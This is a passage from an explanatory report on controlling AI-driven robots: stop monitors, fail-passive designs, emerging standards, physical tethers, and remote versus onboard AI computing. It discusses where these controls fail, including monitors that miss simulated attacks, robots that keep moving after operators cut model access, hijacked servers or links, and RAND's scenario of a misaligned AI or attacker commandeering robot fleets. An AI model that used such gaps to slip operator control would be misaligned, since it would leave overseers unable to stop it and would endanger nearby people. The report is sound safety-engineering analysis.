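Three of the four Siemens researchers also helped to develop a program that estimates, while a humanoid is working, whether it could stop safely if someone pressed the stop button at that moment (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*).

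They define the answer as a probability. Let x be the robot's state when the stop begins, including its posture and motion. Then

V(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable standing pose in time, with no fall or collision on the way, given x).

The robot counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least some chosen threshold. The answer depends on the program that carries out the stop. Here the program always brings the G1 upright, with both feet on the floor and its arms in a default position, and it takes no account of what is around the robot. (The researchers borrow the idea of a safe final condition from driverless cars, though a car that stops in a traffic lane can be a hazard too.)

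Nobody can calculate V exactly for a humanoid with 29 joints, and learning it from real falls would wreck a lot of robots. Sun and colleagues instead recorded a real G1 as it picked up an object, carried it and put it down. An augmented-reality headset overlaid a simulated environment on the scene, so that collisions could happen in simulation rather than in the laboratory. They then replayed the states in a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and noted whether it ended safely. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome.

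The machine can stop easily at most points in the task, and thousands of examples from those points teach the network little. After each round of training, the method collects more examples from the parts of the task where the network's errors were largest. In tests using only simulated data, this reduced the number of examples from 12,564 to 7,339. The network still recognized 87.9% of the unsafe states, compared with 89.2% for one trained on the larger set.

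Stopping was more dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down the object than while it was walking. In a typical unsafe stop, the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something as it moved to the default pose. Keeping a humanoid upright is therefore not enough to make a stop safe, because the stopping movement can hurt a person standing close to the arms.

On five new recordings from the real G1, the monitor recognized 94.1% of the unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In simulation, the most cautious setting caught 99.4% of unsafe states but accepted only 62% of safe ones, while the loosest accepted 98.9% of safe states but missed almost a fifth of the unsafe ones. A robot that often halts unnecessarily gets little work done, and its users have a reason to turn the monitor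 off.

Floor friction also affects how well the monitor works. When the researchers raised it beyond the usual range in the simulator, the share of unsafe states the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet gripped the floor so well that a sudden stop tipped it over the edges of its feet, a kind of fall missing from the training data.

Sun and colleagues are wrong to argue that a detection rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a grade in IEC 62061 that corresponds to PL d. A failure rate of 1% per use can be acceptable for a safety function that is needed once a year or less, but this robot entered risky states whenever it picked up or put down an object. If it entered one unsafe state an hour, and the monitor independently missed 0.6% of them, the monitor would miss one about every 160 hours. SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Five months later,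 Ding and colleagues accepted that a monitor of this kind does not by itself establish a PFHD.

The prediction also assumes that the stopping program and the hardware behave as they did in the simulator. If a motor has just failed, or an intruder has altered the program, a high score is unreliable. The monitor is still useful as an extra safeguard. It can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a position where it can't stop safely, and it can show designers which movements to change.

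### Kneeling, brakes and wheels

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, ran into the fail-passive gap in its own products. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, which would have been a sound safeguard on a bolted arm, but Digit could fall when communication with the controller failed.

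Agility next gave Digit a category 1 stop and an onboard safety controller that meets PL d according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). The category 1 stop has an advantage over the one in the G1 cell. If a timer cuts the power at the end of the stop, the motors stop even when the walking program has failed, though the robot may fall. But the PL d rating covers the safety controller, not the legs that have to carry out the stop. Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

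Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without protective walls. The robot can avoid people, stop, or sit down when they come close, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility has a commercial reason to want this. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner.

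A kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall, and if its knees and feet support it well enough, it may stay up without power. Kneeling could therefore make a machine that needs active balance nearly fail-passive.

The robot still needs a working controller to kneel. The time it takes to kneel also counts toward T, so a slow descent would require more distance from people. The robot also has to detect a person before it starts to kneel. A barrier protects people even when the sensors miss them, but Digit 5 relies on AI to interpret its sensor data.

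Agility runs this detection on IGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer that combines AI processing with safety functions. It may be the kind of safety-rated onboard computer that the G1 lacked. But even when the computer works correctly, the neural network running on it can fail to recognize a worker half hidden by boxes. Agility wants developers to measure such failures and keep monitoring their models after deployment.

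Brakes help less than one might expect. If they lock the leg joints when the power fails, the robot becomes a statue, and a statue in mid-step falls over. Brakes are useful at the end of a controlled stop, when the robot is already kneeling or has both feet on the floor, because they can then hold the pose without power. (An overhead support line can catch a robot that falls anyway, but it limits where the robot can go.)

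Wheels can remove the problem. On a wheeled robot from the Danish company MiR, the emergency stop cuts the power at once and springs apply the brakes, according to MiR's *Safety functions overview*. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, requires at least PL d for the emergency stop, and Texas Instruments lists safe torque off as the drive function for it. A humanoid torso on a broad, heavy base with four wheels can use the same method. It can't climb stairs, and it could still tip over if it braked hard with a load held high. A robot that balances on two wheels still needs power to stay upright, as a biped does. For work on flat factory floors, though, a stable wheeled base is easier to make safe than any legged design.

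### A standard for robots that balance

Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, speaking as Agility's chief product officer, told an industry audience that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability". One obstacle is that no published standard defines what such a button should do on a robot that falls without power.

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". The term covers any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. According to the ISO proposal, no existing standard fully covers these machines. ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial workplaces.

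In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, an early version that the committee reviews before a wider vote. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That points to publication around mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel European version, which began in January 2026.

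The first part covers the robot alone. ISO plans a second part for finished installations, which involve questions such as where to place a light curtain. Makers will also need agreed ways to test whether a robot stops and falls safely. Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that an 18-month study by the engineering association IEEE called for new test methods for stability and falls.

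ISO 25785-1 will not cover many robots that fall without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it leaves out homes. It also excludes flying robots and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, for instance by remote control. The standard could therefore cover a humanoid steered by its own software but not an otherwise identical one built for a remote driver, although both would fall in the same way.

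## What does a physical tether control?

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a US military research agency's contest for disaster robots. At its trials in December 2013, the robots had safety lines to catch them, power cords, and network cables that carried their operators' commands. DARPA removed all three for the finals in June 2015, as Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams, and research goals for the DRC's finale* (2014) explains. Gill Pratt, who managed the contest, wanted conditions closer to those at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami wrecked in 2011. Robots there had limited battery power, patchy communications and no safety lines.

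Of the three kinds of tether, a power cable limits a machine's energy, a data cable limits the information it receives, and a load-bearing line limits where its body can go.

| Tether | What happens if somebody cuts it | What it leaves free while it is attached |
|---|---|---|
| Power cable | The motors stop, unless the machine has a battery | Any movement within the cable's length |
| Data cable | Outside commands stop, and the machine does whatever its own program tells it to | Any movement the onboard computer can direct |
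| Load-bearing line | The machine can leave, or it falls if it was hanging | The limbs, and anything within their reach |

### Power cables and batteries

A power cable works as a cutoff only if the machine has no other source of energy. ToddlerBot, a small research humanoid, can run from a 15-volt bench supply instead of its battery, according to *ToddlerBot* (2025). If someone unplugs the supply, or the robot pulls out the plug itself, the motors stop almost at once. Full-size humanoids need a heavier cord, since their supplies often exceed 2 kilowatts and 60 volts.

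Most humanoids that companies sell have a battery, and the cable only charges it. Unplugging such a robot starts a countdown. If E is the energy in the battery in watt-hours and P is the power the robot draws in watts, the time left in minutes is

t = 60 × E / P.

Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026), in *Stay Seated*, measured the draw of a Unitree G1, the same model that Siemens put in its work cell. Standing still, the robot drew 111 watts from a 421.2 watt-hour battery. With a full charge, that gives

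t = 60 × 421.2 / 111 = 228 minutes,

or nearly four hours. The measurement lasted only a minute, and a robot that walks or lifts things uses more power. But even at twice the draw, the G1 would keep going for almost two hours. Sitting on a chair reduced the draw to 101 watts, which would add about 22 minutes.

Other makers publish a battery capacity and a running time, which together give the average power draw. 1X lists a running time of four hours for its household humanoid NEO. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives five hours for the Figure 03 "at peak performance", and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* gives about 90 minutes for Spot, a robot dog.

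| Robot | Battery capacity | Average draw | Time left from a full charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, standing | 421 Wh | 111 W | 228 minutes |
| 1X NEO | 842 Wh | 210 W | 240 minutes |
| Figure 03 | 2,300 Wh | 460 W | 300 minutes |
| Spot | 564 Wh | 376 W | 90 minutes |

At its listed walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, NEO could cover 20 kilometers in four hours, though constant walking might drain the battery sooner. For someone standing beside a dangerous robot, a 90-minute delay is as bad as having no cutoff. The delay may never end unless somebody also switches off the charger, because NEO goes to recharge by itself when its battery runs low, according to Humanoid Guide's *1X NEO*.

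On a battery-powered robot, a useful cutoff has to sit between the battery and the motors. ToddlerBot's emergency stop sits there, and it leaves the computer running to avoid losing data in a sudden shutdown. Pulling out the battery would also work, but newer designs make this harder. Figure's first humanoid carried its battery in an external backpack, whereas the Figure 03's battery is inside the torso and forms part of the robot's structure.

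A robot that falls over when it loses power needs only a little stored energy to stop safely. Ten seconds at 2 kilowatts, which should be enough for a humanoid to kneel, takes less than 6 watt-hours, or about a four-hundredth of the Figure 03's battery capacity. A humanoid at a fixed workstation could run from a cable and carry only this small reserve. If the cable's power were cut and the robot kept working instead of kneeling, the reserve would run out in under a minute at the Figure 03's average draw.

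### Data cables

Remotely operated underwater vehicles can do very little without their cable. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so a pilot on a ship steers the vehicle through the cable, which usually carries its power as well. Builders often make the vehicle slightly buoyant so that it drifts upward if the cable fails, but it can still get lost. In 2003 Japan lost Kaiko, a vehicle that had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, when its cable broke.

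Quince, a 26-kilogram tracked robot, had its own battery, but its operators needed a communications cable inside the Fukushima reactor buildings because radio signals did not get through. On its sixth mission, in October 2011, it climbed to the top floor of the unit 2 building. The cable snagged during the mission and failed on the way back. Nuclear Engineering International reported in August 2012 that Quince was still stuck on the third floor. Its replacements had a device that wound the cable in automatically.

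Quince stopped because it had no way to decide for itself where to go. Its motors did not need the cable, so a robot with a capable AI model on board might have found its own way down the stairs. That would have been welcome at Fukushima, but it also means that cutting a data cable may not stop an AI-driven machine. (A robot whose AI runs on an outside computer still depends on its link, much as Quince did.)

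DARPA deliberately pushed its contestants to build robots that could act by themselves. In the finals, it planned to cut the robots' network connection for much of the available time so that operators could not steer them joint by joint. As robots get better at acting by themselves, cutting a data cable becomes a less effective way to control them.

A data cable also gives control only to whoever is at the other end. Many military drones in Ukraine, for example, now trail a fiber-optic cable thinner than fishing line, which carries commands out and video back. These drones have no radio link to jam, and the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, puts their range at more than 30 kilometers. It says Russian fiber-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025.

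A fiber-optic cable makes it much harder for an outsider to take over a drone. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* calls the risk of an enemy intercepting the commands "virtually nonexistent". But the people under attack lose one of their main ways to stop a drone from a distance. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah is now adopting these drones too, and mentions cables as long as 50 kilometers. The fiber doesn't hold the drone back, because it unwinds from a spool and is far too thin to restrain an aircraft.

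### Load-bearing lines

A line meant to hold a drone has to be much stronger. The EU's drone rules (EUR-Lex consolidated text, 2025) cover tethered drones of up to 25 kilograms in classes C2 and C3. The tether must be shorter than 50 meters and able to hold at least 10 times the drone's maximum weight, or about 250 kilograms for the heaviest.

In return, the rules do not require the maker of a tethered drone to provide a procedure for a lost command link or to protect the link against unauthorized access. The first exemption makes sense if the operator can haul the drone in, but the second seems too generous. The tether would stop an intruder from flying the drone to an airport several kilometers away, but the intruder could still crash it anywhere within 50 meters of the anchor, an area of about 7,850 square meters, which is larger than a typical soccer field.

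US law requires more of the tether. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, an "actively tethered" drone weighs no more than 55 pounds and has a taut, load-rated line that supplies continuous power. The ground station must be able to control and retrieve the drone by physically moving the line. The drone must also stay under control if its power fails and start a controlled landing if the line separates. Both it and the humanoid that has to kneel therefore need some onboard energy.

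The U.S. Code lets police, firefighters and other public safety organizations fly drones on such a tether up to 150 feet without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, a pilot certificate or an airworthiness certificate. The operator must still keep the drone in sight and may not fly it directly over uninvolved people. The tether keeps the drone away from most air traffic but doesn't protect people underneath.

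Engineers usually test humanoids on a line hung from an overhead frame or gantry. At the 2013 DARPA trials, these lines caught robots that would otherwise have hit the ground. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* points out that these machines are heavy and that many suffered serious damage in falls. The line is there mainly to protect the robot, and people nearby can easily overestimate how much it protects them.

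In a video from May 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid hanging from a frame in an unidentified Chinese factory suddenly began to thrash its limbs close to two workers. Heise's *Malfunction* reports that nobody was hurt. According to New Atlas, the H1 weighs 47 kilograms and can produce a joint torque of 360 newton-meters. Half a meter from the joint, that amounts to a force of 720 newtons, roughly the weight of a 73-kilogram person. The tether held the robot up, but the motors still had power and the limbs could hit anyone within reach.

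Accounts differ on how the incident ended. Heise writes that the test engineers switched the robot off. In Boing Boing's *Humanoid robot goes haywire, attacks human workers* (2025), a worker pulls the crane back and the robot stops moving once it hangs in the air. Lifting it may have helped, or the power may have gone off at the same time. In both accounts, the robot was already tethered when it started thrashing.

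Lifting a robot off the floor can also make it thrash. Later in 2025, a second H1 thrashed while hanging, and its owner, Cix Liv, blamed human error. His team had run a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground, according to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. A program that keeps a robot balanced relies on the floor pushing back against its feet. In the air, its corrections don't have the expected effect, so it may keep making larger ones.

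The support can also fail. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* describes footage of a suspended H1 whose thrashing made the crane collapse. A frame that can carry a robot's weight may still tip when the robot jerks sideways, so it needs a wide, heavy base or bolts in the floor. People should also stay out of reach of the limbs and keep an emergency stop at hand, because only cutting the power will stop the robot moving.

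### Jobs that suit a tether

A tether most obviously limits a machine's range. Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone operator, says in Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) that fiber-optic drones typically have a range of 10 to 20 kilometers. Some have reached 32 kilometers, but only by flying low and straight to spare the cable. The fiber is also getting more expensive because data centers need it too, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable*.

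Indoors, a cable can catch on stairs, doors and rubble long before it runs out. A stiffer connection makes retrieval easier but slows the work. In 2024, engineers at Fukushima used a set of pipes to push an extendable robot called Telesco toward melted fuel inside a reactor. The robot needed a week to get there and another week to come back, according to ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*. The mission started almost three weeks late because someone had put the pipes in the wrong order.

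A tether's limits are tolerable in a reactor, where losing a robot is costly and people can't go in to fetch it. Underwater vehicles need a cable anyway, for communication. A drone that hovers in place over a fire with a camera also loses little by being tethered, and it can stay up much longer than a battery would allow. Bolted factory arms already run on mains power and don't need to leave their workstations.

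Tethers are also practical for the first tests of a new AI model on a humanoid, because the robot doesn't need to go anywhere. The laboratory can leave out the main battery and supply power through a cable, hang the robot from a well-anchored gantry, and remove the radios and send commands by wire. The power cable then lets the laboratory cut the robot's main power, the gantry limits where it can move, and the wired link limits what it can communicate with.

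Driverless cars and delivery robots can't do their jobs while attached to a cable. A household humanoid could in principle work within a few meters of a socket, but it would be of little use upstairs, and the cable could trip the family or the robot.

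## Does running the AI on a remote computer keep the machine under control?

In the 1990s, a group at the University of Tokyo built robots whose computers stayed outside their bodies, because serious AI needed large parallel computers that a light, agile robot could not carry. Inaba (1997), in *Remote-Brained Robots*, describes separating the "brain" from the body and connecting the two by radio. One of the robots had two arms and two legs, like an ape. Its brain stayed in what *Vision-equipped apelike robot based on the remote-brained approach* calls the "mother environment", where it could include a powerful vision system.

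The group then had to make fast and slow programs work together. Reading sensors and driving motors have to happen without delay, but deciding what to do next takes longer. *Design and implementation of brain real-time part for remote-brained robot approach* (1997) splits the brain into two layers, with the real-time work on a network of small processors and the decisions on a workstation. Kagami, Inaba and Inoue (1997), in *Construction and Implementation of Software Platform in Remote-Brained Robot Approach*, had the fast layer store its latest sensor results so that the slow layer could read them at any time. They used the system for two-against-two robot soccer. They left reflexes that run from sensor to motor without the slow layer for future work.

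Both layers sat outside the body, so the Tokyo robots depended on the radio for nearly everything. Builders today usually keep the fast layer on the robot and run only the slow one remotely. *A Predictive Application Offloading Algorithm Using Small Datasets for Cloud Robotics* (Penmetcha, Kannan and Min, 2021) dates the term "cloud robotics" to 2010. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a version of Google DeepMind's robot model in which the large part runs in a data center and responds within 160 milliseconds. A small decoder on the robot turns the response into movements. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds, but each response contains several movements, so the robot still gets 50 new movements a second.

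Companies differ in how much computing they move off the robot. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on a single data-center chip. NVIDIA's DreamZero, which predicts video of the near future and derives the robot's actions from it, needs two such chips.

Power is a large part of the reason for running the AI remotely. A current data-center chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, whereas a humanoid in normal motion draws a few hundred watts in total. Such a chip would drain a humanoid's 2-kilowatt-hour battery, the size Chiam and colleagues give, in about an hour and a half. That is longer than their estimate of "minutes" but still far too short for a working day. Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots, draws 40 to 130 watts but has only about a tenth of the data-center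 chip's computing power.

### Which loops can leave the robot

A control loop reads the sensors, works out a correction and sends it to the motors, over and over. It can run on a distant computer only if the answer comes back before the next correction is due. The Next Web's *Your robot can’t be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already* puts this as

L + k × σ ≤ B.

L is the average delay, including the time the computer takes to calculate. σ is the standard deviation of the delay, which measures how much it varies, and k is a safety factor. B is the loop's time budget.

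Penmetcha and colleagues measured an average round trip of about 30 milliseconds over a fast wired connection between an Amazon data center in Ohio and a laptop that simulated the robot. The table compares that delay with four control loops, without adding time for variation in the delay or for calculation.

| Loop | Time budget | Left after a 30 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and motor commands, 500 times a second | 2 ms | Nothing (28 ms too late) |
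| Whole-body tracking, 50 times a second | 20 ms | Nothing (10 ms too late) |
| Movements from camera images, 10 times a second | 100 ms | 70 ms |
| Planning, once a second | 1,000 ms | 970 ms |

A better internet connection can't make a distant computer fast enough for the balance loop. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a 2-millisecond round trip limits the computer to a distance of 200 kilometers, even if it calculates instantly. A computer in the same room, connected by cable, can be fast enough, so the rule doesn't exclude every computer outside the robot.

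Variation can matter more than the average. Suppose a loop has a budget of 150 milliseconds and k is 3. A link that averages 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 2 needs 106 and passes. A link that averages only 80 but has a standard deviation of 40 needs 200 and fails. (Network delays also tend to have rare, very long outliers, which a standard deviation describes badly. Chiam and colleagues instead use the delay that 99% of requests stay under.)

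A loop that runs ten times a second is a borderline case. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), a survey, breaks down the 100 milliseconds in each cycle for a two-armed robot whose model runs in the cloud. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, and moving the camera images through the robot's software usually takes another 6 to 18. That leaves 2 to 24 milliseconds for the network, less than the round trip to Ohio. Using the camera makers' own software cuts the image transfer to as little as 1.5 milliseconds, which leaves at most 28.5 for the network.

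Designers get around this by sending movements in batches. The robot arm in *vla.cpp* receives S actions, carries them out at intervals of Δt, then waits a time L for the next batch. Its average rate is

f = S / (L + S × Δt).

With 25 actions per round trip, at intervals of 0.05 seconds, the arm should perform 18.4 actions a second when the round trip takes 111 milliseconds and 5.1 when it takes 3,653 milliseconds. The measured rates were 17.7 and 5.0, so a delay 33 times as long made the arm only about three and a half times slower.

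But while the robot works through a batch, it acts on old information. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) notes that an answer from the cloud is based on the scene when the camera took the picture, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot moves. *Offload or Overload* (2026) found that extra network delay made a robot model less accurate, although a faster chip in the remote computer could compensate.

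### What operators gain

Operators who run the model on their own servers can record every instruction it sends, block the dangerous ones and switch the model off, all without physical access to the robot. Someone who has the robot can't copy the model or retrain it to remove its safety training.

Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* describes how the check on instructions could work. The model would send proposals that the robot would not have to obey. Each would state the task, the conditions that must hold before the robot starts, limits on speed and force, an expiry time, and what to do if the check fails. A computer near the robot would approve, change or reject each proposal and keep a record for later investigation. Controllers on the robot would always have the final authority to stop it.

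Ando reports no tests of this design, and results from software suggest that the filter would miss things. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a trial where Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight every time. A robot's filter also has to judge physical consequences, and do so quickly. Its checks of speed, force and position against fixed limits are likely to be the most dependable part, because they are much easier than judging whether a task is harmful.

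After operators switch off the model, the robot can still finish its last batch of movements. With DreamZero that takes up to 1.6 seconds, in which a hand moving at one meter per second would travel 1.6 meters. If instructions expired after 500 milliseconds, as in Ando's example, the hand would travel half a meter. But a short expiry time needs a fast, steady link, or the robot will keep running out of valid instructions and stall.

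The people who make the decision are even slower. Axios reports that OpenAI's new procedure for dangerous software agents gives staff 30 minutes to identify a false alarm before they must pause the activity. That might be fast enough when a model has begun to misjudge its tasks across a whole fleet, but someone standing next to a thrashing robot needs the emergency stop.

Makers also have commercial reasons to choose remote computing, so operators may get these powers even if no rule requires them. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that a server with a high-end chip answers up to three times faster than a computer on the robot, despite the network delay, and that running the model on board can shorten battery life by up to about 45%. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), even a consumer graphics card reached over Wi-Fi was faster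 than Jetson Thor, a computer built to run on board robots. Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill, Foukas and colleagues at Microsoft found in *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (2026) that moving the AI off the robot can also help the robot succeed at more tasks.

### What the robot can do without the server

A robot cut off from its server still has its onboard software. On a humanoid, that includes the programs for balance and walking, and probably some for avoiding obstacles. The Next Web recommends designing a robot to be safe without a connection, so that losing the network makes it "less clever, not less safe". That is good advice for preventing accidents, but a robot that can operate safely offline can also keep moving after its operators have cut off its access to the model.

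The onboard part can be more capable than its size suggests. In *VLA-ULAP* (2026), a very small predictor on the robot chooses movements from fresh camera images, and the robot calls the large remote model only occasionally. Those calls help the robot complete its task, so the predictor would presumably make more mistakes without them, but it could still move the arm. An operator who wants the robot to stop when the link fails has to program that separately, for example with a watchdog timer like the one in the Siemens work cell.

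Much of the security case for remote computing rests on the idea that a hijacked robot is of little use without the AI that runs it. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US research organization RAND, argue that a robot that lacks the hardware to run a large model is "likely less useful" to an attacker with advanced AI. This is right up to a point, because an intruder who gets into such a robot for an hour couldn't leave a capable model running on it afterwards.

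However, a robot built for remote computing already sends out a camera feed and receives movement commands. An intruder who takes over that connection can control the robot with a different model, running on a rented server, or steer it by hand. The robot's small onboard computer wouldn't prevent this, because the robot doesn't need a large one to work. A lack of onboard computing therefore protects against hijacking only if the intruder also can't use the connection.

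### One link and one server

Running the AI remotely gives intruders a new way to reach the robot, because the robot has to accept instructions over a network while it works. A robot with its AI entirely on board can work with its radio switched off. Encryption and authentication make it much harder for a stranger to send false instructions, but they don't help if the intruder has broken into the server, because the server's commands carry the right credentials.

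Many robots can also depend on one shared server. Chiam and colleagues tested DreamZero on a B300, one of NVIDIA's data-center chips, and found that one chip could serve seven robots in turn. 99% of answers arrived within 1.16 seconds, inside the 1.6-second limit, and no robot ran out of instructions. A server with eight of these chips could therefore run 56 robots. The test assumed a nearby server with a 10-millisecond network round trip, and it used a shortcut whose effect on the quality of the robots' work nobody had checked.

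Suppose that a server and a robot's own computer are each out of action for one hour in a thousand. Each robot then loses the same amount of working time whether it relies on the server or its own computer. If 56 robots carry their own computers and the faults are unrelated, two or more will be down together about 0.15% of the time, and all 56 practically never. If they share a server, all 56 will be down together 0.1% of the time, because one fault stops them all (a common-cause failure). Large numbers of driverless cars have already stopped at once on roads in San Francisco and Wuhan.

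Operators can send each request to two servers in different places and use whichever answer comes first. This makes a stall much less likely if the servers' faults are unrelated. It could also make the robots more vulnerable to an intruder, since breaking into either server might be enough to send them false commands.

An intrusion is also more serious than a fault, because a failed server leaves 56 robots without new instructions, while a hijacked one can give all of them harmful instructions at once. The operator can use the same server to correct every robot in a few seconds, so remote computing gives more power both to the operator and to anyone who takes the operator's place. Limits that each robot enforces itself, such as a maximum speed, would prevent some of the damage, provided the server can't change them.

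### Models that fit on the robot

Remote computing can limit a robot only while capable models are too big for it to run on board, and those models are shrinking quickly. On December 4, 2026, Multiverse Computing presented two versions of Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.5 model that are about 60% smaller than the original. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) says the smaller versions ran on an onboard computer where the original ran out of memory. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* identifies the computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Super with 8 gigabytes of memory and reports that one of the smaller versions scored 30.8% on a benchmark, against 20.5% for the original.

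Onboard AI has also become faster. In September 2026, the Chinese company 无问芯穹 and two universities released software that cuts the time π0.5 needs to answer on Jetson Thor from 278 milliseconds to under 26, according to 智东西's *上海AI独角兽，开源具身端侧推理引擎，延迟降至26ms* (2026). The robot's own computer can now answer before a signal could return from the data center in Ohio. For this model, remote computing has lost much of the speed advantage that *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* found in February.

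General-purpose models are also starting to run without a remote computer. In November, Edge0 (2026) released a model with 145 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It writes and debugs code, plans projects and works offline on a laptop, using at most 29 gigabytes of memory. That comes to 1.6 bits per parameter, so the software must compress the model severely or keep part of it out of memory. Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes. The cheaper Jetson T4000 has 64 and costs $1,999 in bulk, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches physical AI models for next-generation robots*. Memory alone would therefore no longer prevent a model of this size from running on a robot, though Edge0's figure of over 80 tokens (word fragments) a second is for a laptop.

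The largest robot models are still too demanding to run onboard. DreamZero would make less than one prediction a second on a Jetson Thor, and Chiam and colleagues expect big developers such as Google DeepMind and NVIDIA to keep the heavy reasoning in data centers. But an attacker only needs a model good enough for the job, and NVIDIA also offers Cosmos 3 Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on Jetson Thor. Some customers will also insist on onboard models because their wireless coverage is patchy or they don't want to send camera images to a server, as *VLA-HWBench* (2026) notes.

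### RAND's proposals

Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine mobility, hands that can manipulate objects, and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Each is useful by itself, but a robot with all three could do almost any physical job without help. If millions of these robots share a weakness, an attacker or a misaligned AI might be "one software update or hack away" from controlling them.

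The worst case Vermeer and colleagues describe is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while driverless vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports account for a third of the country's container shipping capacity. The researchers give no probability for such an attack. They think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings, and accept that AGI may be a long way off.

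They list nine possible rules for mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones.

| Subject | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| AI in the controller | Only narrow AI, specialized for navigation and the task, with no AGI |
| New controllers | No AGI may write or download one without direct human authorization and supervision |
| Incoming radio | Only from authorized sources, such as an encrypted channel for a human controller |
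| Movement | Limits on speed, range of motion and torque, where the job allows |
| Software updates | Only while the robot is at rest and wired to an authorized charging station |
| Human control | Secure wireless access, so that authorized people can steer a robot away from danger |
| Keep-away signals | Receivers that respond to transmitters at sensitive sites, a form of geofence |
| Shutdown | Receivers that let authorized people trigger a safe shutdown by radio |
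| Status | A beacon that announces the robot's location and condition |

The rule about updates is one of the more practical ones. An intruder could no longer replace the software of a thousand robots over the air while they work, and a bad update couldn't take effect mid-task. Urgent fixes would have to wait until the robot next charged, which would be within hours for most humanoids. But the rule does little for a robot whose model runs on a server, because someone could change the robot's behavior by changing that model, without touching the software on the robot.

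The rule about radio goes further, though it makes exceptions for a channel to a human controller or supervising authority and for passengers of a driverless car who want to go online. Read literally, it would not allow the constant link to an AI server that remote computing needs. Vermeer and colleagues are in effect proposing a robot with a modest specialized model on board and almost no outside connections. Such a robot would resist hijacking better than one with a small computer and an open link, but it would be much less versatile.

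Shutdown receivers are a problem for robots that need power to stay safe. Vermeer and colleagues want a malfunctioning robot first to avoid people, then to avoid critical infrastructure, and then to move to a safe place and wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land should crash where it will do the least harm. This requires working sensors and navigation, which may be what has failed. A receiver wired to the motor supply would work even then, but it could not control where the machine comes down. Anyone who stole the receivers' codes could also stop every robot in a city.

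The paper's broader principle is that a robot should have only the hardware its job requires, and that makers should have to justify anything more. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. The principle works well for arms, hands and motors, which a software update can't add, but less well for computing. GamesBeat reports that Boston Dynamics and other humanoid makers have fitted Jetson Thor for ordinary navigation and manipulation. The same computer could run an intruder's model. Vermeer and colleagues don't say how much computing is too much. If regulators had set a 32-gigabyte memory limit in 2025 to exclude very large models, Edge0's model would now fit under it.

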